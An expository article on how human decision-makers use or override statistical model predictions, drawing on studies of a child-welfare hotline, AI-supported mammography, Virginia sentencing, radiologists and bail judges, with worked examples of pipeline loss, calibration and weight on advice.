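# When a person has the last word on a model's prediction, and the model never learns the result

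## What happens between a model's prediction and the final decision?

Hospitals, courts, banks and public agencies use statistical models to inform decisions that a person still makes. Such a model is a program built from records of past cases that estimates something about a new one, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether an X-ray shows a tumour, or whether a defendant will turn up for trial. The estimate goes to a *decision-maker*, such as a loan officer, radiologist or judge, who can accept, change or ignore it. A final decision that differs from what the model predicted or recommended is an *override*.

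Developers usually build the model to predict accurately, but accuracy alone doesn't determine how good the final decisions are. The decision-maker may wrongly override a good prediction or catch a bad one before it does harm. Often nobody uses the results of the final decisions to correct the model, and the decision-maker may never hear how an override turned out.

### One call to a child-welfare hotline

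When someone phones the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to report possible child neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending it for investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the steps. The county's software first gathers what its databases hold about the children and adults involved: demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records. These are the features, written x. Two models use x to estimate two probabilities for each child: that the child will be placed outside the home, and that somebody will phone about the child again. The software converts the probabilities into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score on the call.

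The worker also knows what the caller said, which is not part of the models' input. Facts about a case that are available only to the decision-maker are called *private information*, written z. The worker makes a final decision, d, with access to the score, x and z. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the software labels the call a mandatory screen-in, and a worker who wants to drop it needs a supervisor's approval.

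The *outcome*, y, comes last. It is what turns out to be true of the case, and it may never be observed. The model predicts placements, which follow an investigation, so when a worker screens out a call, nobody learns whether an investigation would have led to a placement.

A software fault gave some idea of what the worker adds. For a time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some features, so the tool displayed scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. What workers heard on the phone call may not fully explain this, since they could also look up the administrative records themselves.

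### Counting the errors twice

There are two ways to score such an arrangement. *Model loss* is the average cost of the model's errors, counted as if its predictions were the final decisions. *Pipeline loss* is the average cost of the final decisions, after the decision-maker has accepted or changed the predictions. If ŷ is the model's prediction and c(a, y) is the cost of acting on a when the truth is y, then over N cases:

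model loss = (1/N) Σ c(ŷ, y)

pipeline loss = (1/N) Σ c(d, y)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the model makes 200 errors, each counted as a loss of 1. The decision-maker overrides 150 predictions, of which 60 were wrong and 90 were right.

| | Accepted | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Model wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

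The overrides remove 60 errors and add 90, so the final decisions contain 200 − 60 + 90 = 230 errors. Model loss is 0.20 and pipeline loss is 0.23, so anyone who evaluated the model alone would understate the loss in the decisions people actually receive.

The general rule takes one line. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, call an override that corrects an error a rescue and an override that spoils a right answer a regression. They were studying AI methods that overrule a majority vote among AI-generated answers, but the bookkeeping is the same whoever does the overruling:

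change in accuracy = (rescues − regressions) / N

In the example, that is (60 − 90) / 1,000, a loss of three percentage points. When there are only two possible answers, every override is either a rescue or a regression, so if all errors are equally serious, overrides help only if more than half of them correct errors. With three or more possible answers, an override can also replace one wrong answer with another. These replacements don't affect accuracy, so rescues only have to outnumber regressions.

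More than half of a person's overrides must correct errors to improve on the model's accuracy, which is harder than it sounds. If someone overrode predictions at random, only 20% of the overrides would correct errors, because that is how often the model errs. The decision-maker in the example reaches 40%, which shows real skill at spotting errors but still makes matters worse. The more accurate the model, the harder it is to reach half. If it errs in only 50 cases out of 1,000, there are at most 50 errors to correct, so anyone who overrides more than 100 predictions will do net harm.

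Equal costs are a convenience, though, and in medicine they are plainly wrong. Germany's breast-screening programme shows how much hangs on them. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had at least one of their two radiologists reading with an AI system's support. The system gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and tags the least suspicious ones "normal". Radiologists nevertheless recalled 1,905 women in that group whose examinations carried the tag, and found 20 cancers. (Some of the readers worked without the AI display and would not have seen the tag.)

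If every error counts equally, these overrides look dreadful, with 1,885 regressions for 20 rescues. But an unnecessary recall puts a woman through some anxious days and further tests, while a missed cancer may harm her far more. For overrides that change a "no" to a "yes" to break even, the share that correct errors must equal the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. That share is one half if the two harms are equal. On the German figures, the overrides break even if a missed cancer is about 94 times as harmful as an unnecessary recall. No dataset can settle whether it is, so somebody has to judge the relative harm before anyone can compute a pipeline loss.

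De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that hotline call workers have to weigh predicted risk alongside resources, recent investigations and the content of the call. A worker who screens out a high-scoring family because an investigation has just finished may be making a sensible decision that will look like an error in the records. How well pipeline loss measures the quality of decisions therefore depends on the outcome and costs used to calculate it.

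Even so, that figure corresponds to what happens to people. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) gave the example of a risk score provided to a judge in a bail case. The score may be the best available in isolation, but it has its effect through the judge's decision. They concluded that developers should train and evaluate the whole pipeline, though doing so has its own difficulties.

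### Assistance, combination and delegation

The hotline is a case of *assistance*, in which the person decides after seeing the prediction. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as by far the most popular of three arrangements. In the second, *combination*, the person and the model judge separately and a formula merges their judgments. Astronomers have identified supernovae this way, pooling volunteers' classifications with a neural network's. In the third, *delegation*, each case goes either to the model or to the person. Online platforms often have a model remove obviously prohibited content and leave the ambiguous cases to moderators.

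*Deferral* means that the model hands over a case without making a prediction. A model should sometimes make a prediction even when it is unsure. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting melanoma, which may be poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should still make the prediction. A sensible rule for deferral therefore has to account for the doctor's weaknesses as well as the model's. Private information makes this harder, because the rule uses only x and can't be used to identify the cases where z would have made the doctor the better judge.

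The same model can give different results depending on how people use its predictions. In the study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists read every examination, and cancer detection was 17.6% higher than in screening without AI, while recalls were 2.5% lower. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if radiologists had skipped every examination tagged normal, leaving the model to decide more than half the examinations alone. Detection would have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15.0% lower. The calculation uses past cases and assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining examinations just as they did.

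A weakness of AI assistance is that the prediction comes first, which leaves the person to tell good advice from bad (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026). The paper tests an alternative in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently and a human tiebreaker settles disagreements. In a comparison covering more than 50,000 human choices, this method did better than giving people advice with explanations, except where human accuracy was no better than chance. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it too rarely.

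Assistance is common partly because organisations tend to put models into processes where people already made the decisions, and partly because a person may have to stay in charge. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) sorts cases by whether a human must keep control of the final decision and whether the human and the model have different information. According to the paper, automation should do better when the two have roughly the same information and no rule requires a person. When a person must decide and has different information from the model, the problem is how to show that person when to trust the model. From here on, the main subject is this kind of assistance.

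### Training, retraining and confidence

*Training* is how developers produce the model. They start with a large set of past cases, each pairing features with the answer the model should give, and reduce model loss on those cases by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the answers as closely as possible. The German mammography models were trained on more than two million images, with answers taken from radiology reports, annotations and biopsies.

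Once in use, a model of this kind normally stays fixed. Given the same x tomorrow, it will return the same prediction, whatever happened to today's patient. It changes only through *retraining*, in which developers repeat the training process with new or corrected data.

A prediction usually comes with a confidence, such as "80% likely". This can help the decision-maker choose which predictions to question, provided the confidence is *calibrated*. Confidence is calibrated when probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the cases given 80% turn out true. More formally, Nalisnick and colleagues divide the cases into groups and call a model calibrated if the probability it assigns to each case equals the average frequency in that case's group.

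The choice of groups matters. About 6 in every 1,000 women in the German study had breast cancer. A model that gave each of them a probability of 0.6% would be perfectly calibrated over the whole group but useless to a radiologist.

A model can also rank cases usefully while stating probabilities that are far off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances on open problems in geometric analysis and then attempt them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Still, it solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. The model had picked the problems itself and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, which favours overestimates, so the gap between its estimates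 and its success rate might be narrower on problems somebody else had chosen.

Accuracy does not guarantee reliable confidence either. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 language models answered 200 four-choice questions and gave a probability with each answer. Their scores were the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The paper also stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the two models' scores were both 0.103 to three decimal places.

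Even a well-calibrated prediction may need adjusting when the person knows something the model doesn't. Suppose the hotline model assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 calls, and 80 of the predictions come true. Suppose also that the caller describes an injury in half of those calls, and that 48 of those 50 predictions come true, compared with 32 of the other 50. The 80% is correct as an average, but for a worker who has heard the call, the right figure is 96% if the caller described an injury and 64% if not. The screen doesn't show which way to adjust the 80%, or by how much, so the worker would have to learn that from how earlier calls turned out.

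### Two returns that can go missing

Results could travel back from a finished case to two places.

*Feedback to the model* is any use of final decisions, overrides or outcomes to change the model, typically through retraining. Preece, Armstrong and colleagues (2018), in *Hows and Whys of Artificial Intelligence for Public Sector Decisions*, draw the full cycle, from input data through model, human judgement, decision and action to data on the results. They write that those data "may feed back" into the training set. This happens only if somebody records the outcome, matches it to the original prediction and decides to retrain.

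The results could also go to the decision-maker, who needs to find out which overrides corrected an error and which introduced one. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) treats this as a joint problem in which "both sides have to learn to act optimally". The machine has to learn what to recommend, and the person has to learn how to interpret the recommendations in light of facts the machine lacks.

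Results can be used to update the model without being shown to the person who makes the decisions, and vice versa. A bank could retrain its model every year on loan repayments but never tell its loan officers which of their overrides turned out badly. A hospital could review missed tumours with its radiologists every month while the supplier left its model unchanged.

In the German study both were missing, at least for a time. Besides tagging examinations as normal, the system raised an alert when a radiologist had found nothing suspicious in an examination that the model scored as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. Eisemann and colleagues could not tell whether those rejections were correct or had missed cancers, and expected to find out only after two to three years of follow-up.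 Meanwhile the supplier updated the AI models three times, but never with data from the study.

Feeding outcomes back to the model takes more than adding new cases to the old ones, because the decisions may have affected which cases are available. A bank, for example, sees repayments only on the loans it grants. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) uses the term "ML model feedback loop" only when the final decision alters the data used for later training or validation. If the bank could record features and outcomes for every applicant regardless of the decision, there would be no such loop, although the model could still learn from the results. The paper separately classifies cases in which the decision changes the outcome before anyone observes it.

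People in the field often describe assistance as having a "human in the loop", which suggests that the model receives feedback. In an older machine-learning usage, it did: developers asked people to label uncertain cases and trained the model on the labels. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, prefer "AI-in-the-loop" when the human is in control and the AI only supports them. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the word "loop" because a return path "is precisely what is absent from the workings of decision systems". By the common usage, a radiologist who rejects an alert is in the loop even if the rejection never reaches the model and the radiologist never learns the outcome.

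## How do people use a prediction they are free to change?

People mostly use a prediction in one of a few ways, and the same person may switch between them from one case to the next. Counting overrides doesn't show which way a person used it.

### Adjusting, accepting and sorting

When the prediction is a number, people often move their own estimate part of the way towards it. Psychologists call the size of the move the *weight on advice*:

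weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (prediction − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer puts an applicant's chance of default at 30%, sees that the model predicts 50%, and settles on 35%. The officer has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the prediction, so its weight is 5/20, or 0.25. The weight would be 0 if the officer had ignored the model and 1 if the officer had adopted its prediction.

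The best weight on the model's prediction is often between 0 and 1, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the person's errors and the model's are unrelated, and neither tends to err high or low, the best weight on the model is the person's average squared error divided by the sum of the two average squared errors. With typical errors of 20 points for the officer and 10 for the model, that gives 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8. In practice the errors are correlated, because both estimates draw on many of the same facts. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight in this example rises to 1, and the officer's own estimate adds nothing.

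People with many cases may instead accept every prediction above some level of confidence and work out the rest themselves. Say an insurance examiner has 1,000 claims, accepts the 700 predictions that come with at least 90% confidence, and investigates the other 300. If the model's confidence is calibrated and averages 95% on the accepted claims, 35 of those predictions will be wrong. An examiner who gets 85% of the investigated claims right adds 45 errors, for a total of 80. But if only 85% of the accepted predictions are right, 105 of them will be wrong instead of 35, and without investigating those claims, the examiner won't find out.

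People can also use a prediction only to choose which cases to examine closely. An admissions officer with 40 hours for 200 applications can spend five minutes on each and another 20 minutes on 70 of them. If a score picks the 70, it affects who gets a close reading, even if the officer then decides from the file alone.

A selective American university introduced scores for roughly this purpose in 2021–22, after it made admissions tests optional. Officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, but no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two models of similar accuracy that gave different scores to over 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, they randomly chose which model's score the officer saw. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully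 raise an applicant's chance of admission. One would expect this result if officers used the scores only to organise their reading, but also if they hardly looked at them.

### Following too much and too little

*Automation bias* is following a model's prediction despite available information that it is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish two forms. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when pilots rely on cockpit alerts and stop looking for trouble themselves. In an error of commission, they act on a wrong recommendation, such as one for an unnecessary invasive test. In *algorithm aversion*, the opposite failing, people reject a model after seeing it make mistakes, even though it is more accurate than they are.

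The override rate alone can't reveal either aversion to a model or automation bias. A doctor who accepts 95% of predictions may be complacent or may have an excellent model. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 predictions are right, and a reviewer follows 80% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The reviewer rejects 180 good predictions and accepts 80 bad ones. A researcher might diagnose aversion from the good predictions alone, or automation bias from the bad ones alone.

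To show automation bias, researchers need cases where the model was wrong and the person could have noticed. Ideally, other people judge the same cases without the prediction, and if they do better, the prediction made the first group's judgments worse. To show aversion, researchers need people who reject a model they have good reason to think is better, and a comparison group that hasn't seen the model make mistakes.

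*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which participants chose between relying entirely on a model's forecasts and relying entirely on their own. Most of those who knew nothing about the model's performance chose the model. Those who had seen it make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were much more likely to reject it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

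According to Lee and colleagues' summary, *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person. The paper also points to how widely people rely on algorithms for web searches, spelling, dating and investment. This finding and the finding that people are averse to algorithms can both hold if people start out well disposed to an algorithm and turn away after seeing it make a mistake.

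How people use a prediction also depends on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly studied diagnosis in cockpits, hospitals and control rooms, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Research on aversion has mostly studied forecasts of what people will do, where any forecaster will often be wrong. Some of the disagreement between the two may therefore come from the difference in tasks. People also over-rely on predictions more when the task is complex or time is short, and less when they have to answer for the decision.

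### What a little control does

The 2016 experiments tested whether letting people change a model's forecasts would reduce their aversion to using it. Participants estimated real high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test from nine facts about each student. The model used the same nine facts, so participants had no private information. They knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to choose in advance whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. The researchers varied how much participants who chose the model's forecasts could change them.

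| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Chose the model (laboratory) | Chose the model (online) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles on each | not tested | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles on each | not tested | 68% |

The laboratory experiment had 288 participants and the online one had 816. People were much more likely to choose the model when they could change its forecasts, but how much they could change them made no detectable difference. Those who chose the model changed its forecasts by less than the limit allowed, on average by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was ten and by 1.3 when it was two.

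Another group in the laboratory saw every forecast and could use it however they liked. Their answers differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who made their forecasts without seeing the model's. This suggests a weight on advice of about 0.56, though comparing two groups gives only a rough figure.

A third experiment, with 818 people online, tested whether the benefit would last after participants received feedback. They made ten forecasts using an assigned method, learned their average error, and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been free to adjust the model's forecasts, 30% chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to do so. However, the second group had made no forecasts of their own, so they had no evidence of how badly they might have done.

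In the second round, people who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with about 20 for those who adjusted without limit and 24.5 for those who used only their own judgement. People who used the model's forecasts unchanged had an average error of 18.2, so the small adjustments made little difference to accuracy. They were useful mainly because they kept people from abandoning the model.

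This reluctance probably isn't all about algorithms. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of a model's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by five percentiles raised the share who chose to use the person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who chose to use the model's from 46% to 69%. People disliked committing to forecasts they couldn't change, but they disliked it less when the forecasts came from a model. Some apparent algorithm aversion may be a wish to keep some control.

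### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges have reasons to depart from a prediction that participants in the test-score experiments did not have. In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of nonviolent drug, fraud and larceny offences. The score added up points for age, employment, criminal record and other facts to predict a new felony conviction within three years. If the score was low enough, a ticked box on the front of the sentencing worksheet showed that *diversion* was recommended. Diversion meant a sentence without jail or, in more serious cases, a short jail term instead of prison. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation.

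Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were much alike except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be behind bars, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation had an effect, but judges followed it in only 44% of the cases where it appeared. (Most convictions come from guilty pleas, so prosecutors had a hand in these decisions as well.)

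Much of the disagreement between judges and the score was about age. Being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more previous incarcerations added only 9. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Among offenders with the same score and the same guideline sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance with the score would have raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older offenders, but the actual rise was 4 percentage points.

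This doesn't look like algorithm aversion, because a judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think them less to blame. The model predicts reoffending, but the judge also has to decide what punishment is fair. To check whether judges were spotting risks that the score had missed, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from court records. It didn't predict when judges would depart from the official score. But the second score also relied on recorded facts, so the check can't rule out that judges were responding to something they noticed in court.

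Judges also used their discretion unequally. Among offenders not recommended for diversion, they were about three percentage points less likely to grant it to black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores.

Judges also seem to have treated the absence of a recommendation as information. The tool for nonviolent offenders could only recommend leniency, yet overall incarceration didn't fall, because judges became harsher towards offenders without the recommendation. A separate tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores protected judges from blame for lenient sentences. Many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more harm than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

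The score's influence faded. Judges granted diversion to 45–50% of low-risk offenders in the early years and to 35–40% later, and the difference in sentences at the cutoff was greatest in the first two years. Perhaps the training and novelty wore off, or perhaps judges tried the score and didn't find it useful. One Virginia judge who wasn't interested in the score compared using it to going to a psychic.

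### Wrong scores at the hotline

Private information and access to the original records mattered more at the Allegheny County hotline, where a software fault had produced wrong scores. Workers sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after the county introduced the tool in August 2016, probably because the agency already investigated as many as it could. But the tool changed which calls they sent. Of the calls that the model's correct scores would have labeled "mandatory", they sent 58% before the tool was introduced and 71% after.

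The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues compare calls with similar displayed scores but different correct scores. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the calls whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been about the same.

The screeners avoided many errors of omission, which come from following a score that is too low, but fewer errors of commission, which come from following one that is too high. They noticeably discounted scores that were too high only at the top of the scale, and they still screened in 57% of the calls wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with 66% of all calls with that label.

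A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the model would have produced with correct data, and even a correct score can be a poor guide to a child's safety. But what social workers found when they visited the families supports the same conclusion. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, and for 15% of the rest.

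These workers had learned the job before the tool existed. Nobody knows whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would have caught as many mistakes. It is also unclear whether an explanation beside each score would have helped, since it might have exposed the fault or discouraged workers from checking the records.

### Why a trial may not predict the rollout

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge's or call worker's tendency to follow the model depends partly on the trial used to measure it, so a single trial can't measure it once and for all. They represent a judge as having a default decision for each case. When the recommendation differs from that default, the judge follows the recommendation with a probability that changes with experience.

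One influence is exposure. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score in only some cases may carry on as before in all of them. In its simplest form:

chance of following = b + a × (share of past cases with a score)

Suppose the judge's baseline, b, is 0.2 and the strength of the effect, a, is 0.6. A judge who sees scores in half of all cases then follows a contrary recommendation 50% of the time, and one who sees them in every case follows it 80% of the time. Suppose also that in 30% of cases the score recommends detaining someone the judge would have released, and that it never recommends the reverse. In a trial that shows scores in half of each judge's cases, a score would raise detention by 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points. After a full rollout, it would raise detention by 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 points.

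A trial can also exaggerate the model's effect, because a judge can act on only so many high-risk warnings and becomes less likely to follow each one as they accumulate. Suppose the chance of following a warning starts at 0.8 and drops by 0.5 times the share of past cases with a warning. If 40% of scores are warnings, the chance would be 0.7 in a trial that covered half the cases and 0.6 after the rollout.

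People trust a model less as they see it make more mistakes. Hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could lose trust this way. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that one widely used system raised alerts for 18% of all hospital patients yet missed 67% of those with sepsis. But people often don't find out about a model's mistakes, and mistakes they don't know about can't lower their trust.

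The evidence for this account is still limited. Raji and Liu ran simulations using data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a single judge saw risk scores only in even-numbered cases. Changing how the simulated judges received scores altered the estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women but hardly at all for white men. The simulations assume that judges behave as the equations describe, so they can't show that real judges do.

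The researchers who ran the Dane County trial had tested whether scores in earlier cases affected later decisions, and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test only reshuffled the order of the cases. The judge's overall share of cases with scores stayed the same, so the test could not have detected an effect of that share. Their objection seems right, though the effect remains unproven. The direction of the capacity effect is also disputed, since some studies find that overloaded people rely on recommendations more.

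A better trial would give some judges scores in every case and others none. Even that might not have been enough in Virginia, where the score stayed on the worksheets but its influence shrank after two years. A short trial at the start would have measured that influence only when it was strongest.

### Who decides, and who knows what

When deciding whether to automate, it helps to ask whether a person must make the decision and whether that person has private information. The answers also determine what a designer has to solve.

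| | Person and model have similar information | Person has private information |
|---|---|---|
| A person must decide | Keep harmful changes small without putting people off the model | Help the person see when private information should outweigh the prediction |
| The organisation can choose who decides | Find out whether the person adds anything | Send each case to the better judge, or record the missing facts so that the model can use them |

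A limit on adjustments suited the test-score experiments because the participants knew nothing that the model didn't. At the hotline, such a limit could have been dangerous. For some calls that should have had the mandatory label, the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low on a 20-point scale, yet workers screened in these calls about as often as correctly labelled ones. Under a rule that allowed only small changes, many of those families might never have had a visit. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

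The table leaves out the decision-maker's goals. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored suggestions about the best employment programme for each jobseeker, and warns that frontline staff may disregard a tool if they disagree with its goals. In Virginia, a more accurate forecast of reoffending would have done little to persuade a judge who thought young people deserved leniency. Leaving age out of the score would have made it less accurate, but judges might have found it more useful.

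## Are the final decisions better than the model's or the person's alone?

On average, people do better with an AI system's help than without it, but worse than the person or the system alone, whichever is better. This is the main result of *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 1,955 measured effects from experiments in 420 papers.

A person and a model together show *augmentation* if they do better than the person alone, and *synergy* if they also do better than the model alone. If a doctor gets 70% of diagnoses right, a model gets 85%, and the doctor using the model gets 80%, there is augmentation because the doctor has gained ten points. There is no synergy, because the model alone would have done five points better.

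The experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and creative quality, so the researchers converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical score lies from the average), with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

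| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly traditional | Generative only |
| Augmentation (*g*) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (*g*) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The earlier figures come from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is reassuring. The newer one left out simple predictive models, such as the risk scores used in Virginia and at the Allegheny hotline, so the 2024 figures are the better guide for those tools.

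The synergy figures deserve more caution than the augmentation figures. Most researchers never tested the AI alone, so the 2026 estimate uses only 171 effects from 54 experiments. Eight of those experiments were outliers, and without them the estimate shrinks to −0.20. The estimate is also biased slightly downward. Whichever of the person or the AI scores higher alone does so partly by luck, so a combination exactly as good as the better of the two would tend to score below zero.

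The results also vary widely. I², an estimate of how much of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy in the 2026 analysis. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.7% for the 2024 analysis. An average over such different experiments is a poor guide to what will happen in a particular hospital or bank.

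Some of the variation depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations gained when people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. In 2026, they found that people improved most on their own performance when the AI was better. These findings are compatible because a person working with a better AI has more to gain from its advice, but will do worse than the AI alone if they overrule it too often.

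In the 2026 analysis, results were also better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, and augmentation was greater when the AI's output came with an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as ideas to test in future experiments. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

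### Radiologists and the same X-ray

Many of these experiments used volunteers or online workers, but Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray and sometimes also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system had only the X-ray, so the history was the radiologists' private information.

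Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' errors by 4%.

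The average combines two opposite effects. The predictions improved decisions when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and made them worse when it was unsure. The worse decisions are odd, because someone who used the predictions correctly would do at least as well with them as without them, whatever the AI predicted.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI. They described the change with an equation in log odds, where the odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

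log odds with AI = d × (log odds without AI) + b × (evidence from the AI)

An ideal reader would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count as evidence only what the AI added to the reader's own impression. The radiologists' d was 0.88, but their b was only 0.26, so they gave the AI's evidence far too little weight. This mistake alone would have wasted some of the AI's benefit without making anyone worse off, because the radiologists would still have moved in the right direction.

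The harm came from a second mistake, which was that the radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own impression, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and for one patient a radiologist estimates a 60% chance while the AI predicts 30%. Since 30% is well above 10%, it looks like further evidence of disease. A radiologist who reads it that way and uses the weights above will raise the estimate from 60% to about 67%.

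But an X-ray that looks suspicious to a radiologist usually looks suspicious to the AI too. If the AI normally gives such images 60% or more, a prediction of 30% is a sign that the radiologist may be wrong and should lower their estimate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that treating the two judgments as independent would move the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's prediction made the radiologists less accurate.

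They also worked out who should read each X-ray, given how the radiologists actually behaved. For one common finding, the best policy gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who couldn't see the AI's prediction. Even when a missed diagnosis was treated as very harmful, the policy gave radiologists only about half the cases. If radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist who could see the prediction.

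These results come from one AI system, published in 2019, and 48% of the radiologists improved with it. In the German breast-screening study, by contrast, radiologists found more cancers with AI support. However, that study did not randomly assign radiologists to use the AI, and it measured cancers found, while Agarwal and colleagues measured agreement with specialists.

### Judges who override

Judges deciding on bail also see a prediction and can ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' overrides in one US city, using methods that account for the missing outcomes of people who were never released. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most judges' overrides were no better than random.

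*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and that their overrides improved both accuracy and fairness. A court that banned overrides would lose those improvements, though on these figures it would gain more than it lost. It would do better still if it could let only the good judges override, but it can't identify them from how often they override.

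The Dane County trial, whose data Raji and Liu used in their simulations, produced a more favourable picture of judges. It was a randomised test of the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula converts the score into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature with no deposit. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases. A judge saw the assessment in about half of them.

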